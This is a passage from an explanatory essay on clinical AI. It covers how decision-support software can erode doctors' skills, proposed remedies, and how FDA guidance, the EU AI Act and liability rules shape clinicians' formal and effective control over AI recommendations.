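The simplest way to keep a skill is to work without the system some of the time, for instance by switching off CADe on one day in ten. But if CADe raises the adenoma detection rate by about five percentage points, as it did at the US veterans' hospitals, a doctor who does 20 of her 200 yearly colonoscopies without it will fail to find an adenoma in about one more patient a year. It is also unclear how much unassisted work is enough. The Polish endoscopists did about half of their colonoscopies without AI, and even that may not have protected their skills.

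Delayed feedback avoids this drawback when the image stays available, because a resident who records her findings before seeing the software's marks can still correct her report before it goes out. She should also get the biopsy result weeks later, because otherwise she would learn the software's errors along with its correct answers. Experiments in which clinicians judge a case before seeing the AI's answer have measured their accuracy with AI, but not whether they keep their skill over months. An LLM tutor can also give a hint instead of the answer. He et al. cite research from outside medicine in which people who received hints lost less skill than people who received complete solutions.

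A training programme also needs to test residents with the system off, because results with AI can exaggerate what they can do alone. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes an experiment with logic puzzles in which people who had asked for AI help solved 3.42 items a minute after losing it, compared with 3.86 for people who had not asked. Weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask, so AI didn't necessarily cause that gap. But the users' scores with AI also overstated how well they did without it, which makes those scores a poor basis for certification.

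Tests of how trainees work without AI need supervision. In an early pilot for Shen and Tamkin's trial, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the next pilot, which had stricter warnings, about 25% still did. Tired residents would probably break a no-AI rule on a take-home exam at least as often.

Simulation lets residents practise for failures that are too rare or dangerous to wait for. An instructor can insert a wrong recommendation or switch the system off halfway through a case. In *Could using AI erode a doctor's ability to think?*, an article from the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC), Robert Wachter of the University of California, San Francisco, points to airline pilots, who must pass simulator tests every six months. He suggests building AI tools that periodically test their users. But such tests protect only the skills they include.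 The airline pilots in Casner and colleagues' study, for example, were much better at flying by hand than at navigating.

Hospitals could also track each clinician's unassisted results, but each clinician may have few unassisted cases. If a doctor with a true detection rate of 28% does 20 unassisted colonoscopies a year, chance alone will usually put her yearly rate anywhere between 10% and 45%. A hospital would have to combine results from several years or several doctors, or test everyone on the same recordings.

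| Remedy | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Regular cases without AI | Proposed. Studies have followed doctors who alternated, without comparing different amounts of unassisted work |
| Own reading first, correction afterwards | Tested for accuracy with AI, not for keeping skill |
| Hints instead of solutions | Tested outside medicine, where hints did less harm |
| Tests with AI off | Can reveal weak skills, but untested as a way to protect them |
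| Simulated cases and failures | Routine in aviation, proposed for clinicians who use AI |
| Tracking unassisted results | Used in research, untested as a way to prevent loss |

### What the endoscopy society asks for and what hospitals do

The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy's *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy* (Mori, Kopylov and colleagues, December 2025) contains six statements on what should happen at each stage.

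Endoscopists need basic competence in ordinary endoscopy and enough knowledge of AI to judge a product critically before they adopt it. The curriculum also calls for courses with hands-on practice on approved systems. Training should cover automation bias and its opposite, algorithm aversion, in which people ignore a system after seeing it make a mistake. It should also teach endoscopists not to base decisions on AI alone.

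Under the last statement, units should monitor measures such as the adenoma detection rate before, during and after adopting AI. If the figures show harm, the unit may consider removing the system. It may also need a "washout", a period without AI to see how its doctors perform unassisted.

At least 90% of voters agreed with each statement, but the statements rest on expert opinion because there were no suitable prospective studies. The vote took place in February 2025, six months before the Polish study was published. The curriculum doesn't specify how large a fall should lead a unit to remove the system, or how long a washout should last. It also leaves open whether trainees should start with AI immediately or after learning the basics, which is hard to reconcile with its requirement for basic competence first. The experiments by He and colleagues give reason not to assume that starting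 later is better, although reading a still scan is easier to teach than steering a camera.

In October, Diaz (2026) reported in *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* that US hospitals were introducing safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgement. Banner Health, a hospital system, examines every AI tool before it reaches trainees, according to Dyrda (2026) in *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine*.

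According to the AAMC article, medical students at the University of Missouri might have to decide which parts of an AI answer are accurate and which are invented. A teacher at George Washington University sometimes has students solve problems with their laptops closed. A professor at the University of Georgia recommends that students think first, check with AI second and then reflect on whether it helped them learn. The article reports no results for any of these methods.

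### Which skills deserve keeping

Clinicians who spend time maintaining an old skill have less time for patients or for learning something new. Wachter no longer knows how to read a map and says "that's fine". Chehade, the surgeon who once feared that colleagues trained in keyhole surgery wouldn't know how to open an abdomen, now thinks they rarely need to. Oettl and colleagues compare AI to the calculator, which in their view freed mathematicians to work on harder problems. They expect doctors to move towards supervising AI, performing complex procedures and talking with patients, and they think deskilling becomes a legitimate concern only when AI does a whole task by itself.

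That last claim is hard to defend. If the fall in Poland was a loss of skill, it happened with software that only drew boxes. Supervising AI also requires some of the skill the AI replaces, as the engineers' low fault-finding scores suggest.

Chehade's example works because the new technique eventually provided a way to deal with its own failures. Detection software doesn't do this. When it misses a growth or stops working, the doctor has only her own eyes to rely on. Chehade adds that such solutions don't arrive unless people work towards them.

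However, clinicians need skill to catch the system's errors and to work when it fails. According to Tanner's report, Poon, the Duke Health executive who raised the possibility of deskilling, told the same conference, "When the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable." But even skilled clinicians can miss many of the system's errors. In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, very experienced radiologists misjudged most of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion.

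Predictions that a skill will become obsolete can also be wrong. At the same conference, Theo Zanos of Northwell Health recalled that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had predicted a decade earlier that AI would soon displace radiologists, who are now in short supply. AI has improved enormously since then, so a similar prediction might be right today. But training too few radiologists would be a worse mistake than training too many, because a shortage takes years to repair, while a surplus wastes some of the trainees' time.

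Two physicians, Parsons and Rodman, think doctors should keep some responsibilities however accurate AI becomes. *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (UVA Research News, 2026) lists weighing a patient's circumstances, accepting risk and answering for the outcome. If they are right, the dispute is mainly about skills that software can also perform, such as spotting a growth or naming a disease.

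### How to decide

For each of these skills, a hospital can ask how often clinicians need it, how serious its absence would be, and how quickly they could relearn it.

Clinicians need their skills to catch the system's errors as well as to work without it when it breaks down. Suppose a radiologist reads 5,000 scans a year, and her software is wrong on 1% of them and out of order for two days, or about 40 scans. She sees about 50 wrong outputs a year. If she would catch half of them with her skill intact and a tenth without it, the skill prevents about 20 mistakes. If losing the skill would cause six additional mistakes per 100 scans read alone, keeping it prevents only another two or three during the breakdown. With these invented numbers, the hospital should spend most of its practice time on cases where the software is wrong, and less on reading with the software off.

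The harm from lacking a skill depends partly on whether the patient can wait. A hospital can postpone a routine colonoscopy until the software works again, but a patient who is struggling to breathe needs help immediately. Being able to relearn a skill quickly therefore helps if a hospital gives up a system for good, but not if the system fails in the middle of a shift.

The table applies the three questions to four skills. The entries are rough judgements, which a hospital should replace with its own figures.

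| Skill | Need without AI | Cost of lacking it | Time to relearn | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remembering the dose of an uncommon drug | Occasional | High, unless another reference is at hand | Minutes | Let it go and keep another reference |
| Spotting adenomas | Whenever the software misses one or fails | Moderate | Perhaps weeks | Practise regularly without AI |
| Recognising a dangerously ill patient | Daily | Very high | Perhaps years | Teach every trainee without AI and keep practising |
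| Opening an abdomen in an emergency | Rare | Very high | Perhaps years | Keep it in a small team that trains on simulators |

Learning a skill for the first time takes longer than relearning it. An experienced radiologist who has relied on software for a year might need a few weeks of practice to read well alone, while a resident who never learned might need years and a good teacher. A hospital can therefore let its experienced doctors practise a skill less often and still require every new resident to learn it once. If it requires neither practice by experienced doctors nor training for residents, it will lose the skill by the time the doctors who could teach it retire.

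## What laws and hospitals require of human control

A hospital can have a doctor sign every decision that requires a particular skill, even if its doctors have lost that skill. The signature protects the patient only if the doctor could have recognized and corrected a wrong decision before signing.

### Formal and effective control

A clinician has formal control if nothing happens to the patient until she approves it. She has effective control if she can notice when the software is wrong and act on that. To do that, she needs information that would reveal the error, time to examine it, the competence to understand it, and the authority to overrule the software.

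Suppose software gives a doctor 100 wrong outputs in a year. In 80 cases, the screen or the patient's record contains something that would reveal the error. She has time to look properly at half of those, or 40. She recognises the error in 30 of them and feels free to overrule the software in 24. If she then loses skill and recognises only 10 of the 40 errors, she will overrule the software about eight times. She has signed all 100 decisions in both years, so her formal control hasn't changed. A better display would do little to help her, because she no longer knows what to look for. (The numbers are invented, but any real chain of this kind is only as good as its worst stage.)

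Professional bodies tend to ask for formal human control, but worry about whether it is effective. In *Artificial intelligence in echocardiography*, Bennett, Wild and colleagues (2026) set out the British Society of Echocardiography's position on AI in heart ultrasound. They want health professionals to make the final decisions, but warn that people who supervise an algorithm passively are likely to make more errors than people who regularly intervene. Some AI tools now guide the ultrasound probe so that someone with little training can obtain usable images. That person could sign the report without being competent to check it because, as Bennett and colleagues point out, they may not recognise a poor image or a serious abnormality.

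### When software escapes US device regulation

In December 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act removed some decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) doesn't review such software before it goes on sale. The statute, which the US government publishes on govinfo, has four conditions for the exemption, and software must meet all of them:

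1. It doesn't analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a laboratory instrument or monitor.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a diagnosis, a single blood result or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It is meant to let her "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

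The first condition keeps software for mammograms, colonoscopies and retinal photographs under regulation, no matter how easily a doctor can check the output. Under the same condition, a single blood sugar result counts as information, while the readings of a continuous glucose monitor count as a pattern.

The fourth condition comes closest to effective control. The FDA's guidance document *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) recommends that developers tell the doctor who the intended users and patients are and what data the software needs. They should also explain in plain language how they built it, whose data they used and how well it performed in studies. For each patient, the output should show problems such as missing values.

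One of the FDA's examples is software that reads a patient's record, including her last mammogram report, and lists follow-up options. The developer trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites, and the follow-up decision isn't urgent. The FDA would still regulate the software because the doctor can't find out which details of the record it used, whether the training data resemble the doctor's own patients, or which factors drove the advice.

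All of this concerns what the developer intends and discloses. The FDA says that some developers may need to test whether users can work with the disclosed material, but it doesn't ask for evidence that doctors with this material catch wrong advice. The experiments on explanations give good reason to doubt that they reliably would. The exemption therefore relies most on doctors to check the advice in cases where the agency doesn't check the software.

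The statute lets the government bring exempt software back under regulation if it finds that serious harm to health is reasonably likely. The government must then consider whether professionals have a reasonable opportunity to review the basis of the advice, and the setting in which they use the software. Those are better questions than whether a manual contains the right information, but the government has to ask them only when it proposes a formal order, which must allow at least 30 days for public comment.

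### What the FDA changed in January 2026

The FDA published a new version of its guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it with a minor correction on 29 January. The guidance describes the agency's current thinking and doesn't bind anyone.

The largest change concerns software that gives a single recommendation. According to FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, the 2022 version treated software as a device if it gave the user one answer instead of a list of options. Under the 2026 version, a specific answer still fails the third condition, but the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device requirements if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other conditions. This policy is called enforcement discretion. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency hasn't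 changed its reading of the statute or defined how developers should judge whether a single recommendation is clinically appropriate.

One of the FDA's examples is a diagnostic tool that shows a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable". The doctor is supposed to review that judgement, but the tool makes it first, and she may never see what was ruled out. The old rule protected her less than it seemed to, because it allowed ranked lists, and radiologists who saw GPT-4's list of five diagnoses mostly went along with the first one even when it was wrong.

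A risk score is also a single output, so enforcement discretion can cover it too. Whether it does depends largely on how soon the doctor has to act:

| The FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules | The FDA regulates as a device |
|---|---|
| Risk of a future heart attack or similar event, from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | The same prediction for the next 24 hours |
| Risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Risk of death in hospital, from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate care |
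| One recommended course of care for chronic low back pain | The same for acute back pain after an injury |

Software for urgent decisions remains a device, although the FDA has changed how it reaches that conclusion. Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a presentation by two FDA officials, explain that the agency no longer considers urgency under the third condition but still does under the fourth. The agency reasons that a doctor in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation, and that automation bias gets worse when people must act quickly.

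### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The US exemption applies to software that a doctor can check, whereas Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of "high-risk" systems to make human oversight possible. These systems include AI in medical devices that need an independent assessment before sale.

Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the people who oversee a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, watch for malfunctions and stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. They must also be able to stop the system and, in any particular case, to decide against using it or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

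Hospitals can't yet rely on the 2024 AI Act's high-risk rules for AI in medical devices, although EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, lists the Act as in force. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed those rules to 2 August 2028, a year after the last date in the Act's original timetable. Its stated reasons include delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

Even then, many systems will fall outside the rules. A manufacturer that sells the first unit of a model before that date can keep selling the model without meeting the rules, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.) A hospital could therefore buy a new copy of an old sepsis alert in 2029 and have no obligations under Articles 14 and 26.

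The amendment also allows the European Commission to limit some of the Act's requirements, including Article 14, where medical device law already gives equal protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where those limits apply. Article 26 isn't among the provisions it may limit, so the hospital's duty to choose competent overseers looks less likely to be limited than the developer's duty to design for them.

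Since July 2026, a separate duty has required employers to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Understanding AI also doesn't ensure that a doctor can recognise sepsis.

### One sepsis alert under both rules

At three in the morning, an alert appears for a hypothetical 66-year-old man who had bowel surgery the day before: "High risk of sepsis. Start antibiotics." The software based the alert on his temperature, heart rate, white blood cell count and lactate, all of which can rise after surgery without infection. The doctor on duty has never met him and is covering 60 patients.

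In the US, the FDA's list of medical devices includes software that detects sepsis from patient information and raises an alarm, because it gives a specific diagnostic output and supports an urgent decision. The manufacturer must therefore meet the requirements for devices. This is a useful safeguard, given that one sepsis model already in clinical use turned out to perform poorly. The FDA also correctly recognizes that a doctor in a hurry can't check the advice, but regulating the software doesn't give her more time to do so.

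In the EU, if the alert counts as high-risk and first goes on sale after August 2028, the developer must explain the alert's limits and let the clinician dismiss it, and the hospital must choose someone competent to respond to it.

| What she needs | US device guidance | EU AI Act | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Recommends detailed disclosure for exempt software, which this isn't | Requires that she can understand the system's limits and interpret its output | The alert doesn't mention yesterday's surgery |
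| Time | Treats urgency as a reason to regulate the software | Sets no minimum, though "support" might include it | Too many alerts for one doctor |
| Competence | Assumes a licensed professional | Requires competent, trained overseers | Nobody has tested her without the software |
| Authority | Assumes that she uses her own judgement | Requires that she can override the output | A hospital protocol tells her to treat every alert |

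Time is the easiest of these to quantify. Suppose the software raises 12 alerts a night, each for a different patient, and a proper bedside assessment takes 15 minutes. The doctor on duty would need three hours to assess them all. If she has only one hour, she can assess four patients and will accept or dismiss the other eight alerts more or less blindly, even if she is licensed and trained, has a manual that explains the software, and has a working "dismiss" button.

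So compliance with either rule wouldn't secure effective control, though the European rule would come closer because it covers the people as well as the product. Hospitals could already test control directly by replaying past alerts, some right and some wrong, in a simulated night shift and counting how many of each kind doctors accept. Neither rule requires this test.

### Who answers for the decision

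Liability varies by country and by case. In general, a clinician may be negligent if she follows or rejects an AI system's advice when a competent colleague would have done the opposite. The hospital may be liable for its staff's actions and for the equipment it chose, and the manufacturer may be liable for a defective product.

In the Shared CAIRE project's mock consultations, the clinicians and the actors playing patients all agreed that the clinician would be liable whatever happened. This was their belief about the law, not a court's finding, but such beliefs are enough to change behaviour. Lawton and colleagues warn that companies which simply add a clinician as the final checkpoint risk turning her into a "liability sink". She would absorb liability for choices that other people made when they built and bought the software, and that she could not influence.

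A clinician is more exposed to blame for overriding a correct alert than for following a wrong one. If she follows a wrong sepsis alert, a patient without an infection gets antibiotics he didn't need, and she can point to the alert. If she overrides a correct one and her patient dies, the hospital's records will show that she dismissed the warning.

The formula for the treatment threshold, H ÷ (H + M), shows how this can change her decisions. Suppose that, for patients, missing sepsis is 19 times as bad as giving needless antibiotics. She should then treat when the chance of sepsis is above 1 ÷ 20, or 5%. But suppose overriding a correct alert would harm her career 99 times as much as prescribing needless antibiotics. Her personal threshold is then 1 ÷ 100, or 1%. She would give antibiotics to patients whose chance of sepsis is between 1% and 5% to protect herself rather than the patients.

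Employers and insurers could push in the same direction. Grosser, Sauerbach and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven German hospital doctors for *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy*. All seven had used an AI system that advises on antibiotics for sepsis. One expected health insurers to "advocate for listening to AI". Another said disagreeing with the AI would make them feel uncertain. But most didn't expect to lose clinical autonomy, and a sample this small can show only that some doctors have these worries.

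Fear of liability may also lead a doctor to avoid the software altogether if she expects blame whether she follows it or overrides it. This is the "off switch" in the title of Lawton and colleagues' white paper.

Hospitals can somewhat reduce the pressure to agree with the software. If it asks for a written reason only when a doctor overrides it, agreeing takes less work. Asking for a reason in both cases, or in neither, would remove that incentive. Moving all liability to the manufacturer would go too far, since a doctor with no liability has less reason to check. It seems fairest to hold her responsible for errors she had a realistic chance of catching. She would then be responsible for the four patients she had time to assess, and the hospital would be responsible for leaving her with eight others she couldn't assess.

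### Who should have the final say

The case against giving clinicians the final say is that they sometimes make the result worse. In both Goh and colleagues' trial and Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 alone outscored the clinicians who used it. If a clinician is less accurate than the system, many of their decisions to overrule it will be wrong.

Even a skilled cardiologist may only be adding noise when she replaces the software's reading of a heart ultrasound with her own. One such reading is ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart's main pumping chamber pushes out with each beat. Bennett and colleagues cite research in which different people's readings of it varied by up to 14% in either direction. Some cancer drugs can damage the heart, so a misleadingly low reading may needlessly delay a patient's chemotherapy.

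Most of these comparisons, however, use written cases or images, and caring for a patient involves more than diagnosis. People who think clinicians should have the final say make four main arguments, some stronger than others.

Accountability is the most common reason given for requiring human control. Some doctors interviewed by Grosser and colleagues argued that they should stay responsible for decisions because they are legally accountable for them. This is close to circular, since the law holds doctors accountable largely because they make the decisions, and legislators could change who is liable. A better version of the argument is that a harmed patient needs someone who can explain what happened and put it right. But a doctor who signed without any chance of noticing the error can't explain much, so this argument supports effective control but not a signature alone.

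Another argument is that the choice depends on what the patient values. Patients differ, for example, in whether they will accept a risk of bleeding to avoid a clot. This is a strong reason to talk with the patient before treatment, but a weaker reason to let the doctor overrule the software's estimate of the risk, because the values that matter are the patient's.

A doctor has a better claim to rely on her own judgment in unusual cases, because she may know something that the software doesn't, such as the operation that explains a fever. Clinical histories helped the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study in this way. Sánchez suggests that clinicians can also draw out a patient's social circumstances and goals for care, while software works only from what someone has recorded. Sánchez labels both points as hypotheses that nobody has tested in a direct comparison. The advantage will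 probably shrink as software reads more of the record. It also helps only if doctors pick the right exceptions, and a doctor can easily persuade herself that an ordinary patient is special.

The last argument is that systems fail, so hospitals need people who can do the work when software crashes or gives an absurd answer. That doesn't mean those people must approve every output on ordinary days, and case-by-case approval doesn't catch every failure. Sánchez notes that clinicians can recognise an obvious contradiction at the bedside, but that routine use of the sepsis model didn't reveal its poor calibration across patients. To find that kind of fault, someone has to compare the predictions with the outcomes of hundreds of patients.

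Taken together, these arguments justify keeping capable people in charge of particular decisions. They don't justify a signature on everything.

### Delegating some tasks and keeping others

According to Lawton and colleagues, NHS England, regulators and the World Health Organization all endorse AI that supports clinicians over AI that replaces them. But hospitals and screening programmes can already hand parts of the work to AI, as the retinopathy software and the MASAI trial showed. All seven doctors in Grosser and colleagues' study opposed replacing physicians as the main decision-makers, but they disagreed about whether AI could decide which patients to treat first.

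Delegation makes most sense for a narrow task with an answer that someone can check later. The hospital needs evidence that, on patients like its own, the software alone does the task at least as well as clinicians who use it. Mistakes should be easy to reverse, somebody must track the results and be able to stop the system, and the hospital or the manufacturer should accept responsibility in advance. A hospital can also delegate only part of a task. Bennett and colleagues report that AI measurements of the heart need more corrections when the image is poor, so a clinic could let software measure the clear scans and have its staff measure the rest, which would also keep them in practice.

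Article 14 requires oversight in proportion to a system's risks and autonomy, but it doesn't require a clinician to approve each output. In the US, the FDA authorised the retinopathy software to work without a specialist's reading.

For the sepsis alert, the hospital could let the software monitor all 60 patients at once, which no doctor can do, and order a repeat blood test whenever it raises an alert, since a needless test does little harm. The doctor at the bedside would still decide whether to start antibiotics. If the repeat tests made eight of the night's 12 alerts look much less worrying, nurses could recheck those eight patients, because a reassuring blood test doesn't rule out sepsis. That would leave the doctor four patients to assess, the most she has time for.
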